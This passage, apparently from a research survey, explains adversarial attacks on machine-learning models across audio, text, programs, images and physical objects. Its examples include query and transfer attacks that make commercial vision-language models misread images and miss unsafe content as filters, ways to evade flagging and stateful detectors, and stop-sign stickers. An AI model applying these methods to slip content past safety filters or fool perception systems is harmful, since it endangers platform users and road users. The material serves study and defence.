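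Carlini and Wagner described the changes as nearly inaudible, but Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that people could easily identify the perturbations in existing targeted attacks. The decibel measure may explain the disagreement, since it compares only the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording, and a faint hiss that speech covers can become obvious in a pause. Qin and colleagues instead used auditory masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones at nearby frequencies, to place the perturbation where the recording would hide it. Their attack kept a 100% success rate on full sentences, and a listening study supported their claim that the changes were effectively imperceptible.

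Attackers can also change very little of the file. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) altered only the lowest bits of some audio samples. They made a speech classifier give a chosen wrong label 87% of the time, without access to its parameters. In their listening study, the noise left people's perception of the clip unchanged 89% of the time.

Compression and playback are harder for a perturbation to survive. Carlini and Wagner withstood MP3 compression with the same straight-through trick that works for JPEG, but the perturbation had to be about 15 dB louder. Added to the average of −31 dB, that makes its peak about 16% as high as the recording's. Withstanding random noise required about 10 dB more. None of their examples still worked when played through a loudspeaker and recorded by a microphone, because the room adds echoes and both devices alter the sound.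 Qin and colleagues made examples that survived simulated room distortion, which is a step towards a real attack but doesn't replace a test in a real room. Earlier attacks had sent hidden voice commands through the air, but they generate new sounds and can't disguise a command as an existing recording.

### Text

Nobody can change a letter by 3%. The smallest possible edit replaces, adds or deletes one character, and a reader may notice it.

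A neural network does turn each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. Moving along the gradient almost always leads to a point that corresponds to no word. The attacker can still use the gradient to rank real words. If the current word has embedding e and a candidate has embedding e′, replacing one with the other changes the loss by approximately

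(e′ − e) · ∇ₑL.

In an invented example with two-number embeddings, a review contains the word "awful" at (2.0, 1.0), and the gradient of the loss there is (−0.5, 1.0). Replacing it with "dreadful" at (1.6, 1.1) would raise the loss by 0.3. Replacing it with "wonderful" at (−1.5, 1.2) would raise the loss by 1.95, but it would also make the review positive, so a positive prediction would be correct. The attacker therefore must consider only words that keep the meaning.

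The text attack that Pierazzi and colleagues include in their comparison does this with GloVe, a set of word embeddings in which words with similar uses lie close together. This filter is imperfect because opposites such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences and can also be close. The attack also swaps characters for similar-looking ones and limits the number of edits. Its designers ran a user study to check that the results were plausible. A plausible sentence may still mean something different from the original, so researchers studying text attacks need to ask people both whether the text seems natural and whether its true label has changed.

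An attacker who can't compute gradients can delete one word at a time and see how much the classifier's score changes. The words whose deletion changes the score most are the ones worth replacing.

An attacker can replace a character with one that looks the same but has a different code. For example, the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most fonts, so people can still read a word containing the wrong one, but a classifier may treat it as unknown. Software can easily counter such swaps by converting look-alike characters to a standard form or rejecting words that mix alphabets. Pierazzi and colleagues note that the attack in their comparison didn't explicitly consider preprocessing.

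### Programs and network traffic

*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) points out that an altered program must still load, run and do what its author intended. Changing one byte of an instruction can crash the program, so attackers often add bytes or code that it never uses. Altered network traffic must still follow the protocol so that the receiving computer accepts it, and it must still have its intended effect on that computer.

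### The formats compared

The gradient column assumes a white-box attacker and a neural network. Table rows, such as loan applications, are included for comparison.

| Format | Smallest possible change | What must be preserved | Can the attacker use gradients directly? | How someone might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 8-bit | One step out of 255 in one colour value | What the picture shows | Yes, but JPEG requires a substitute gradient | Speckle or odd patches |
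| Audio, 16-bit | One level out of 65,536 in one sample | What a listener hears | Yes, but MP3 requires a substitute gradient | Hiss, especially in pauses |
| Text | One character | Meaning | Only to rank possible edits | Misspellings, strange word choices, mixed alphabets |
| Program | One byte | Ability to run, and behaviour | Usually only to guide the search | Unused code, unneeded permissions, crashes |
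| Network traffic | One byte, or a short delay | Valid protocol and intended effect | Usually only to guide the search | Malformed packets, unusual timing |
| Table row | One unit or category in one field | True class, and rules linking the fields | Partly: the result must be corrected to fit the rules | Contradictory fields, checks against documents |

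## How much access to the model does an attacker need?

FGSM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack need the model's parameters, and companies that sell access to a model rarely publish them. A customer sends an image and gets back a list of scores, a single label or a sentence of text. An attacker with only this access has to use a query attack or a transfer attack.

### When the model returns scores

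If the model returns a probability for each class, the attacker can calculate the loss L herself. To measure its slope for one pixel value, she raises that value slightly, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

gᵢ ≈ ( L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h.

Here h is a small step and eᵢ is a perturbation that changes only value i. This estimate, called a finite difference, takes two queries per value. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so one FGSM step takes 301,056 queries, and 20 steps of PGD take about six million.

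The attacker can succeed with a much rougher estimate. For the linear classifier in the square-root argument, a perturbation of 8/255 with every sign right shifts the score by 12.2. If the image scores +1, a shift of 1 is enough, and the attacker can get it by picking the right sign for just over 54% of the values.

She can reach 54% cheaply by testing all the values at once. She draws a random direction u, which is a list of 150,528 random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and measures the slope along it with two queries. She multiplies u by that slope and averages the result over q directions:

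ĝ = (1/q) · Σₖ [ ( L(x + h·uₖ) − L(x − h·uₖ) ) / 2h ] · uₖ.

Each entry of the estimate ĝ is the true slope plus noise that shrinks as the number of directions, q, grows. For this classifier, about 1,600 directions are enough. That takes 3,200 queries, roughly 1% of the number needed to measure every value. Measuring values one by one until the shift reached 1 would take about 24,700 queries. Real networks aren't linear, so the attacker has to estimate the gradient again as the image changes, which raises the total. ZOO, an early attack, measures individual values, and NES, another early attack, uses random directions.

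Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, searches at random instead of estimating a gradient. It starts by adding vertical stripes of +ε and −ε to the image. At each step it picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε, and keeps the change if the loss rises. Each attempt takes one query, and the squares shrink as the attack proceeds. A uniform square can have a large effect on many image networks because their first layers combine neighbouring pixels. On a linear classifier whose weights have random signs, the square's effects would mostly cancel.

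### When the model returns only a label

Finite differences don't work on labels, because a tiny change to an ordinary image almost never changes the label. The only place where it does is the decision boundary. Label-only attacks therefore find the boundary first and then walk along it towards the original image:

1. Start from an image that the model already puts in another class, such as a photograph of something else.
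2. Search along the straight line between that image and the original for the point where the label changes.
3. Move along the boundary to a point closer to the original.
4. Repeat step 3 until the difference from the original is small enough.

Boundary Attack takes small random steps and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original while the label stays wrong. The first version of the attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably, according to *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023).

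HopSkipJump chooses its steps more carefully. From a point on the boundary, it tries n small random changes r₁ to rₙ. It records zᵢ = +1 if the model misclassifies the result and −1 if it doesn't, and then computes

(1/n) · Σᵢ zᵢ · rᵢ.

This is the random-direction estimate, but it uses only the sign of each measured slope. The average direction points into the misclassified region. The attack steps that way, then searches back towards the original input, which usually brings it to a closer point on the boundary.

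RayS is an L∞ attack that keeps only a list of signs, one for each pixel value. It flips the signs in a rectangular block and uses one query to check whether the image is still misclassified at the current distance. If so, it searches for the new, shorter distance to the boundary.

Debenedetti and colleagues ran these attacks on an ImageNet network and counted the queries needed to reach a given median perturbation size. A perturbation with an L2 length of 10 corresponds to a typical change of 6.6 brightness steps per value.

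| Attack | Perturbation size reached | All queries | Queries still given the original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | L2 of 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | L2 of 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | L2 of 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | L2 of 10 | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | L∞ of 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | L∞ of 8/255 | 328 | 244 |

OPT and Sign-OPT are related to HopSkipJump. OPT measures the distance to the boundary along every random direction, while Sign-OPT checks only whether the distance got shorter. Boundary Attack's total is far below 100,000, probably because a length of 10 is a fairly loose target.

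### What a query costs

If a service charged $1 per 1,000 images, one FGSM step using finite differences would cost $301, and a HopSkipJump attack with 1,752 queries would cost $1.75. At one query per second, the first would take three and a half days and the second about half an hour. Prices and rate limits therefore stop only inefficient attacks. They also restrict research. Debenedetti and colleagues note that earlier tests of label-only attacks on commercial systems used only three to five images because of the cost.

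A filter for banned content imposes another cost. If someone uploads a nude photograph and the filter catches it, the service may slow down, suspend or close the account. The last column of the table counts these flagged queries, treating the photograph's own class as the banned one. They make up at least half the total for every attack. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose measuring an attack by

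cost = (all queries × c₀) + (flagged queries × c_f),

where c₀ is the ordinary cost of a query and c_f is the extra cost of a flag. They found a way to exchange one kind of query for the other, based on a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking.

Suppose the attacker wants to locate the boundary to within a thousandth of the distance between her two images. A binary search takes about 10 queries, and the filter flags about half of them. She could instead start from the harmless image and move towards the banned one a thousandth at a time. That can take 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last one. She could also compromise by taking coarse steps until the first flag and then fine steps within the last interval, which takes at most about 63 queries and triggers at most two flags.

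With this change, RayS needed 103 to 181 flagged queries to reach 8/255 in three tests, less than half as many as before, but it sent 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries in total. If these ratios are applied to the 328 queries in the table, the change is worthwhile once a flag costs the attacker about 2.5 to 6 times as much as a query. HopSkipJump benefits much less because it spends most of its queries on random checks around the boundary, and about half of these get flagged whatever the attacker does. The best version reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied unflagged queries by 350 to 1,400. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that this is worthwhile only if a flag costs about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query.

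*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticizes these attacks for ignoring the cost of unflagged queries, which can number in the millions for every hundred flagged ones, and proposes a method that accounts for both. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. The second objection is more serious for an attacker who wants to post one banned picture. If a service suspends accounts after a handful of violations, she would need many accounts to make 103 flagged queries, though Debenedetti and colleagues point out that she can buy them.

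They also tested a commercial detector of nudity and adult content on 200 ImageNet photographs that another detector had labelled as unsafe with high confidence. The commercial detector rates each image from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as a flag. The modified RayS reached a median perturbation of 32/255 with 79 flagged queries, compared with 172 for the original. A change of 32 brightness steps is noticeable, and it is four times the size reached on the ImageNet network. The researchers attribute the larger change to rounding. The commercial detector accepts only whole-number pixel values, so RayS can't detect improvements smaller than one brightness step.

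### Detectors that look for similar queries

A service can also look for attacks by examining a customer's queries together. Query attacks send hundreds of slightly different copies of the same picture, which ordinary customers rarely do. A stateful detector stores a short fingerprint of each recent query, computed so that similar images get similar fingerprints. It raises an alarm when a new query's fingerprint resembles too many of the stored ones.

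Such a detector also counts unflagged queries, so the egg-dropping search is a poor way to avoid it. That search reduces the number of flags by sending many more near-copies.

Attackers can adapt by making their queries less alike. They can crop, rotate or brighten each copy differently so that the fingerprints no longer match. They can also find the detector's threshold first, by sending increasingly similar pairs of harmless images until the service reacts, and then keep later queries just far enough apart. Both methods make the answers less informative, so the attack needs more queries.

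The attacker can also split the queries among several accounts. The defender then has to compare fingerprints across all customers, which takes more storage and produces more false alarms, since many people upload the same popular picture or successive frames of one video. Comparing fingerprints doesn't help against a transfer attack, because the attacker might send only the finished image.

### Attacks that need no queries

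Transfer attacks work because a surrogate tends to rely on the same fragile patterns as the target. Recently, Jia, Qin and other researchers have usually used public image encoders as surrogates, most often CLIP. These encoders turn a picture into a list of numbers that describes its content.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, looked for the layers where surrogates and targets are most alike. They fed 1,000 captioned photographs to two CLIP encoders and two openly available vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images, and measured how similarly each pair of layers arranged the photographs. Sometimes layers just before the final ones matched more closely than the final layers did. Most earlier attacks had used only the final layer, so they may have fitted the perturbation too closely to the surrogate.

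Targeted examples transfer less often than untargeted ones. An untargeted attack only has to cause a wrong prediction, so an altered picture of a dog still succeeds if the surrogate model classifies it as a wolf and the target model classifies it as a fox. A targeted attack that aims for "teapot" transfers only if the same change moves the picture out of the "dog" class and into the "teapot" class in both models.

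Using several surrogates helps because the attacker can look for directions they share. In an invented example, each model's gradient is the sum of a part common to all models and an unrelated private part of the same length. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. One surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.5 with the target's. Averaging four surrogates keeps the common part and halves the length of the private part, which raises the cosine to 0.63. Each further surrogate helps less, and the cosine never exceeds 0.71 because no surrogate's gradient contains the target's private part.

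### Commercial vision-language models

GPT, Claude and Gemini are vision-language models too, but their developers keep the parameters secret. An attacker who wants one of them to misread a picture chooses a second image that shows what the model should see instead. She then minimizes the total difference between the two images' features across M surrogate encoders f₁ to f_M:

minimize Σₘ D( fₘ(x + δ), fₘ(x_target) ), with no value of δ larger than ε.

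In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five surrogates, including three versions of CLIP. They paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 target images and allowed a change of up to 16/255 to each photograph. Their attack matches parts of the photograph and target as well as the whole images, and it randomly varies brightness and colour balance during the search. They asked each commercial model to describe the altered photograph in at most 25 words. They then used GPT-4o to compare this description with the same model's description of the target image, and counted a similarity of 0.5 or more as a success.

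The table compares the new attack with the best earlier one tested on each model. The tests took place in August 2026 and covered GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

| Model | Best earlier attack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.0% | 74.4% |
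| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.5% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Newer versions of a model are not always harder to attack. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were somewhat harder to attack than their predecessors, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was slightly easier to attack than the two older Gemini models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports another attack that succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. None of these tests covers a model released after August 2026.

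Nie and colleagues got similar results with only three surrogates, all versions of CLIP. Their attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models from different developers, ranging from 62.3% on MiMo V2.5 to 85.7% on Grok 4.3. An older attack with the same surrogates averaged 36.2%, so the improvement came from the method, not better access.

Success rates depend heavily on how closely the model's description must match the one the attacker wanted. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, counted a similarity of 0.3 or more as a success and reported a 97% success rate on GPT-5. The rate for the same attack fell to 69% at a threshold of 0.5 and 28% at 0.8. At 0.9, the attack in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) succeeded only 3% to 15% of the time on various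 versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Three people checked 300 of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's results and judged 77.7% to be successes, close to the 79.3% that the 0.3 threshold gave. An attacker can therefore usually make the model describe roughly the scene she chose, but can't reliably control the details.

A perturbation budget of 16/255 is four times the 4/255 often used on ImageNet. Nie and colleagues' average success rate over six commercial models fell from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tried 4/255, where their attack succeeded on 26% of images with GPT-5, 11% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

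Jia and colleagues sent no queries while making an image, but they chose the attack's settings by comparing alternatives on the six older commercial models in the table, with 100 image pairs per model. The attack averaged 85.5% in those small tests and 75.0% on 1,000 pairs. It averaged 66.7% on the five newer models, which are a fairer test because they weren't used for tuning.

In the small tests, removing the random changes to brightness and colour lowered the average from 85.5% to 67.5%. Giving all five surrogates equal weight, instead of adjusting the weights during the search, lowered it only to 80.0%.

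Misreading a picture has practical consequences if the model is a content filter. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to check images for illegal activity, violence, sexual content and shocking content. The models detected 76.3% and 65.7% of the unaltered unsafe images. After the attack they detected 9.1% and 1.0%, and they often described a harmless scene to justify the answer. Letting the model reason for longer didn't consistently help. With GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate on ordinary pictures rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort.

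Universal perturbations work on commercial models too. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) describes one that pushes the model towards a chosen target. On unseen images, it beat the best earlier method by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0, both now old models.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy directly measured how much query access adds to a transfer attack. Their method covers 40 regions of the picture with a grey patch, one at a time, and asks a vision-language model three questions about each altered picture, plus one about the original, for a total of 121 queries. The attack uses the answers to find the regions that matter most and concentrates the perturbation there. They tested one version that questions the target itself and another that questions Qwen3-VL, an openly available model.

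| Target | Questions put to Qwen3-VL | Questions put to the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 70% |

Querying the target added only 4 to 6 percentage points, and with 100 images per model, differences of that size could be due to chance. In the same study, the new method looked far better than two older transfer attacks, which succeeded only 9% and 20% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Jia and colleagues measured 42.5% and 47.4% for those attacks on the same model, with a stricter threshold and ten times as many images, so the new method's real advantage is probably much smaller.

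## How can stickers and printed patterns fool a camera?

In the tests on GPT, Claude and Gemini, the attacker could set every pixel of the image file she submitted. To fool a camera on a car or a building, she usually has to change something in front of it, and the camera creates the image file. Printing, lighting and viewing distance all alter her pattern before it reaches the model.

### What happens to a pattern on its way to the model

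A camera captures less detail from farther away. Eykholt and colleagues attacked a stop sign 76 cm wide, and their classifiers took images of 32 × 32 pixels. Even if the sign filled the image, each pixel would cover about 2.4 cm of it, so any finer pattern would blur. Viewing angle also distorts the pattern, since a sign seen from 60° to one side looks half as wide. Sun and shade change how bright the same ink looks.

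Cameras also add noise, so they may not register a change of one or two brightness steps, which is enough for many digital attacks. Printers can't produce some colours and get others slightly wrong. FGSM and PGD normally change the background along with the object, but an attacker can't alter the trees and buildings behind a road sign, and that background changes as the car moves.

Digital perturbations can survive mild versions of these problems. Kurakin and colleagues (2016) printed FGSM images and photographed them with a phone, and many still fooled the classifier. But the camera faced the page almost squarely, and software used printed codes to straighten and crop each photograph, according to *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017). Other researchers found that small changes in viewpoint often removed the effect.

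### Optimizing over many views

Athalye and colleagues solved much of this problem with expectation over transformation, the averaging method that also helps an attacker prepare for unpredictable crops. For a printed object, each random transformation t covers everything between the colours the attacker chooses and the pixels the model receives. She looks for the altered colouring x′ that does best on average:

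maximize E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) ] − λ · E[ d( t(x′), t(x) ) ].

P is the probability the classifier gives the chosen wrong label y*, and x is the original colouring. The distance between the two colourings, d, is measured as they would appear in a photograph, on a colour scale where equal distances look about equally large to people. A higher λ makes the search favour less visible changes.

In an invented example, pattern A gives the wrong label a probability of 99% in one view and 10% in two others, while pattern B gives it 60% in all three. An attacker who considered only the first view would choose A. The average log probability across the three views is −1.54 for A and −0.51 for B, so an attacker who considered all three would choose B, which produces the wrong label in every view.

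For a solid object, the attacker chooses the texture, the colours on its surface. In a given pose and lighting, each pixel in a picture of the object is a weighted sum of texture colours plus a constant, so she can compute the gradient for the texture from the gradient for the picture. A graphics program recalculates the weights for each new pose.

Athalye and colleagues used this method to print a plastic turtle that a standard ImageNet classifier labelled "rifle". When searching for the pattern, they allowed for any rotation, brightness from half to double the normal level, and errors of up to 30% in the strength of each colour. They then photographed the turtle 100 times while moving around it. The classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in 2. They also made a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso, which was labelled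 "espresso" in 59 photographs and correctly in 10. The classifier always recognized copies with the original colours.

These are only two objects, and the simulated camera distance varied by a fifth, far less than it does when a car approaches a sign. A wider range would generally have required a larger perturbation.

### How the stop-sign attack works

Eykholt and colleagues wanted stickers that would work on a full-size sign as a car drove towards it. Their method searches for the perturbation δ that minimizes the sum of three terms:

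λ‖M · δ‖ + NPS + E[ J( f( xᵢ + Tᵢ(M · δ) ), y* ) ].

Multiplying the perturbation δ by the mask M removes any changes outside the chosen parts of the sign, so the attack can't depend on altering the background.

The first term penalizes the size of the change, measured by a norm such as L1 or L2. Raising λ gives a fainter pattern. For a Right Turn sign, the researchers changed only the arrow and raised λ until the arrow looked merely faded.

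NPS, the non-printability score, penalizes colours that the printer can't produce. Eykholt and colleagues took it from earlier work on eyeglass frames by Sharif and colleagues. For each colour p in the pattern, it multiplies together the distances from p to every printable colour q, and then adds up the results:

NPS = Σ over p of ( Π over q of |p − q| ).

If p is printable, one of the distances is zero, which makes the whole product zero. Suppose a printer can produce only three shades of grey, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Using 0.5 in a pattern adds no penalty, while using 0.7 adds 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.024. The search therefore moves towards printable shades, though it may keep an unprintable one if that helps the attack enough. Athalye and colleagues did not use this penalty. They treated colour errors as one more random transformation, and this method also works when the errors differ from one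 print to the next.

The last term is the expected loss. J is the classifier's training loss for the target label y*. The images xᵢ include real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles and in different light, plus versions that the researchers cropped, brightened or distorted by computer. The function Tᵢ distorts the stickers to match image i. For example, if the sign appears tilted in the image, Tᵢ tilts the stickers too.

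Eykholt and colleagues' attack differs from the turtle attack mainly in using real photographs rather than relying entirely on simulation. They argued that simulated views can miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues replied that taking and preparing many photographs for each attack takes a lot of work, and that the approach does not obviously extend to solid objects.

### Where the stickers go, and why they resemble graffiti

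To find the parts of a sign that most influence the classifier, Eykholt and colleagues first ran the attack with an L1 penalty and a mask covering the whole sign. This penalty grows by the same amount for each unit of change wherever it occurs, so the search keeps changes only where they help the attack most. The researchers then drew a smaller mask over those regions and ran the attack again with an L2 penalty.

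The researchers made the stickers look like graffiti because people often see vandalized signs and ignore them. A driver who notices the stickers may not suspect an attack.

An attacker might not bother with stickers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that she could instead put a bag over the sign, knock it down or cover it with a picture of another sign, none of which takes any expertise. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones anyway. Stickers would matter mainly if they stayed up longer than a bag, or if the attacker needed a specific wrong label.

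### What the stop-sign tests found

The researchers built both classifiers they attacked. LISA-CNN, trained on 17 types of US sign, classified 91% of its test images correctly. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with US stop signs added, classified 95.7% correctly. The attacks were white-box, and the researchers left black-box attacks as an open question.

In the lab, the researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60°. For the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away and travelled at up to 20 miles per hour, then ran the classifier on every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the target label and had recognized the unaltered sign under the same conditions.

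| Classifier | What they altered | Target label | Lab images | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Stop sign, full-size poster | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Stop sign, black and white stickers | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| LISA-CNN | Stop sign, stickers shaped like lettering | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | – |
| LISA-CNN | Right Turn sign, faded arrow | Stop | 73.3% | – |
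| GTSRB-CNN | Stop sign, black and white stickers | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

Each lab test used 15 photographs, so a single photograph changes the success rate by almost 7 percentage points. Some successes were also narrow. From 5 feet away and 45° to the side, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 37% and "Stop" 31%.

The method also worked on household objects. With one sticker on a microwave oven, an ImageNet classifier labelled it "phone" in 90% of photographs.

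### Classifiers and detectors

Eykholt and colleagues cropped each photograph to the sign by hand before classifying it. A car's software first has to find the sign with an object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published photographs and videos of the altered signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real stop signs. The researchers thought the result was so clear that they did no significance test.

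They gave several reasons why a hand-cropped sign is a poor substitute for a detector's input. Cropping tightly and resizing to a standard size cancels most of the effects of distance and angle, so the claim that the stickers withstand those effects remained unproven. Detectors rarely place a box exactly around an object, so the stickers would appear in a slightly different place each time. YOLO also bases each prediction on at least 64 × 64 pixels, which can include the sign's surroundings.

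Eykholt and colleagues later tested part of this objection by randomly cropping the sticker photographs while keeping most of the sign in view. The targeted success rate was 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, but the classifiers still gave some wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases. Loose cropping therefore made the attacker's chosen label less likely but rarely restored the correct one. I think the detectors more likely succeeded because nobody had designed the stickers to fool them. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack on a detector, not that detectors were immune.

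Two months later, three of the same researchers did so in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They used frames from 12 videos to optimize three stop-sign patterns against the detector Faster R-CNN. All three patterns reliably fooled it when the researchers digitally inserted them into new videos. Once printed, two fooled it only occasionally. The third, a much more extreme pattern, worked better, although the researchers noted that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign may have helped.

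In *ShapeShifter*, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) applied expectation over transformation to Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes many overlapping regions that may contain an object and then classifies each one. The attack therefore has to change the label in every region that covers the stop sign, so it minimizes the average loss over all of them. The researchers altered only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering. Indoors, at 5 to 40 feet, their strongest version made the detector report a person instead of a stop sign 87% of the time.

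Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted the sticker attack to YOLO v2, which divides an image into 361 cells and predicts five boxes for each. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to lower its probability in all 1,805 boxes, so she minimizes the highest one:

J = max over all boxes of P(stop sign).

The researchers also moved and rotated the sign at random during the search, because their early patterns failed as soon as the sign changed position in the image. They replaced the size penalty with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which gave smoother patterns that worked from farther away.

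The researchers filmed the finished signs, starting from 30 feet away and continuing until the signs passed out of view. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign. They designed the patterns using YOLO v2, so the Faster R-CNN rows are transfer attacks.

| Detector | Pattern | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | Poster | 85.6% | 72.5% |
| YOLO v2 | Stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% |
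| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Stickers | 58.9% | 18.9% |

These rates include any frames in which the detector would have missed an unaltered sign, so they may overstate the effect. They also depend on the confidence threshold. This version of Faster R-CNN discarded any detection with a confidence below 80%, so a sign detected with 75% confidence counted as missed. Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 30% in their own test, which made it harder for their attack to succeed.

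The stickers did especially badly when part of the sign was outside the frame. In poor light, at long range or from sharp angles, the camera still captured the sign's shape, colour and lettering but not the details of the pattern, and the attack failed.

In an appearing attack, the same team put patterned stickers on a wall and a cupboard, and YOLO v2 wrongly detected stop signs there in 25% to 79% of frames, depending on the video. They filmed from within 10 feet and called the results preliminary.

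The experiments showed that a printed pattern can fool a detector, despite the objection that none could. But they tested the detector alone. A car combines many frames and other information before it acts, and only tests on production vehicles can show whether the attack still works under those conditions.

### Eyeglass frames, patches and clothing

An attacker can also wear a pattern instead of sticking it on a sign. Sharif and colleagues (2016) printed patterns on eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition model identify the wearer as someone else of their choosing. The conditions were easier than on a road, because the photographs were portraits taken from straight ahead, with little variation in distance or light.

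Brown and colleagues (2017) used expectation over transformation to design the universal adversarial patch. *Adversarial camera stickers* (Li, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) describes it as a small piece of paper that makes a classifier label the image "toaster" when placed next to another object. The attacker doesn't have to touch the object. This approach suits attacks on classifiers better than attacks on detectors, because a classifier gives only one label for the whole image, while a detector can detect the patch and the object separately.

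Clothing is harder to use because fabric folds and stretches, so the attacker has to include bending among her random transformations. But clothing can cause errors even when nobody has optimized the pattern on it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* lists pedestrians in shirts printed with road signs among the ordinary situations a self-driving car must handle.

### Stickers on the lens and projected light

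Li and colleagues put a transparent sticker with six small coloured dots on the camera lens instead of altering the object. A dot that close to the lens is far out of focus and appears as a faint, blurred spot. Below a certain size, printing a smaller dot only makes the spot more transparent, so the attacker can't create the fine patterns that digital attacks use. If the spot has colour γ and opacity α at some pixel with original value x, the camera records roughly

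(1 − α) · x + α · γ.

The researchers photographed 50 printed dots to learn which sizes, opacities and colours were possible, and then searched only for the best positions and colours. The sticker affects every picture the camera takes, so one pattern has to work for all views of an object.

The researchers made five camera stickers, each designed to make the classifier give one object a particular wrong label, such as "mouse" for a keyboard, and filmed each object for 1,000 frames. On average, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label in 52% of frames and the correct one in 27%. Unusual angles alone can confuse a classifier, but they would be unlikely to produce the chosen label so often. The 49.6% success rate in the paper's abstract comes from a digital test with ten dots. An attacker needs access to the camera, which is often harder to get than access to a road sign.

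An attacker with a projector can fool a camera without touching it or the object it sees. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations, a method that attacks road-sign recognition with light. Ji, Hu and colleagues note in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) that such attacks work from a distance and leave no trace, but need expensive equipment and suitable lighting.

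### Patches around the edge of a sign

Most sticker attacks on road signs cover the number or symbol that a driver looks at. In December 2025, Ji and colleagues confined the change to a thin ring along the sign's edge, which covers less than 10% of the image on average. A neural network generates the ring and is trained to keep its colour and texture close to those of the surroundings.

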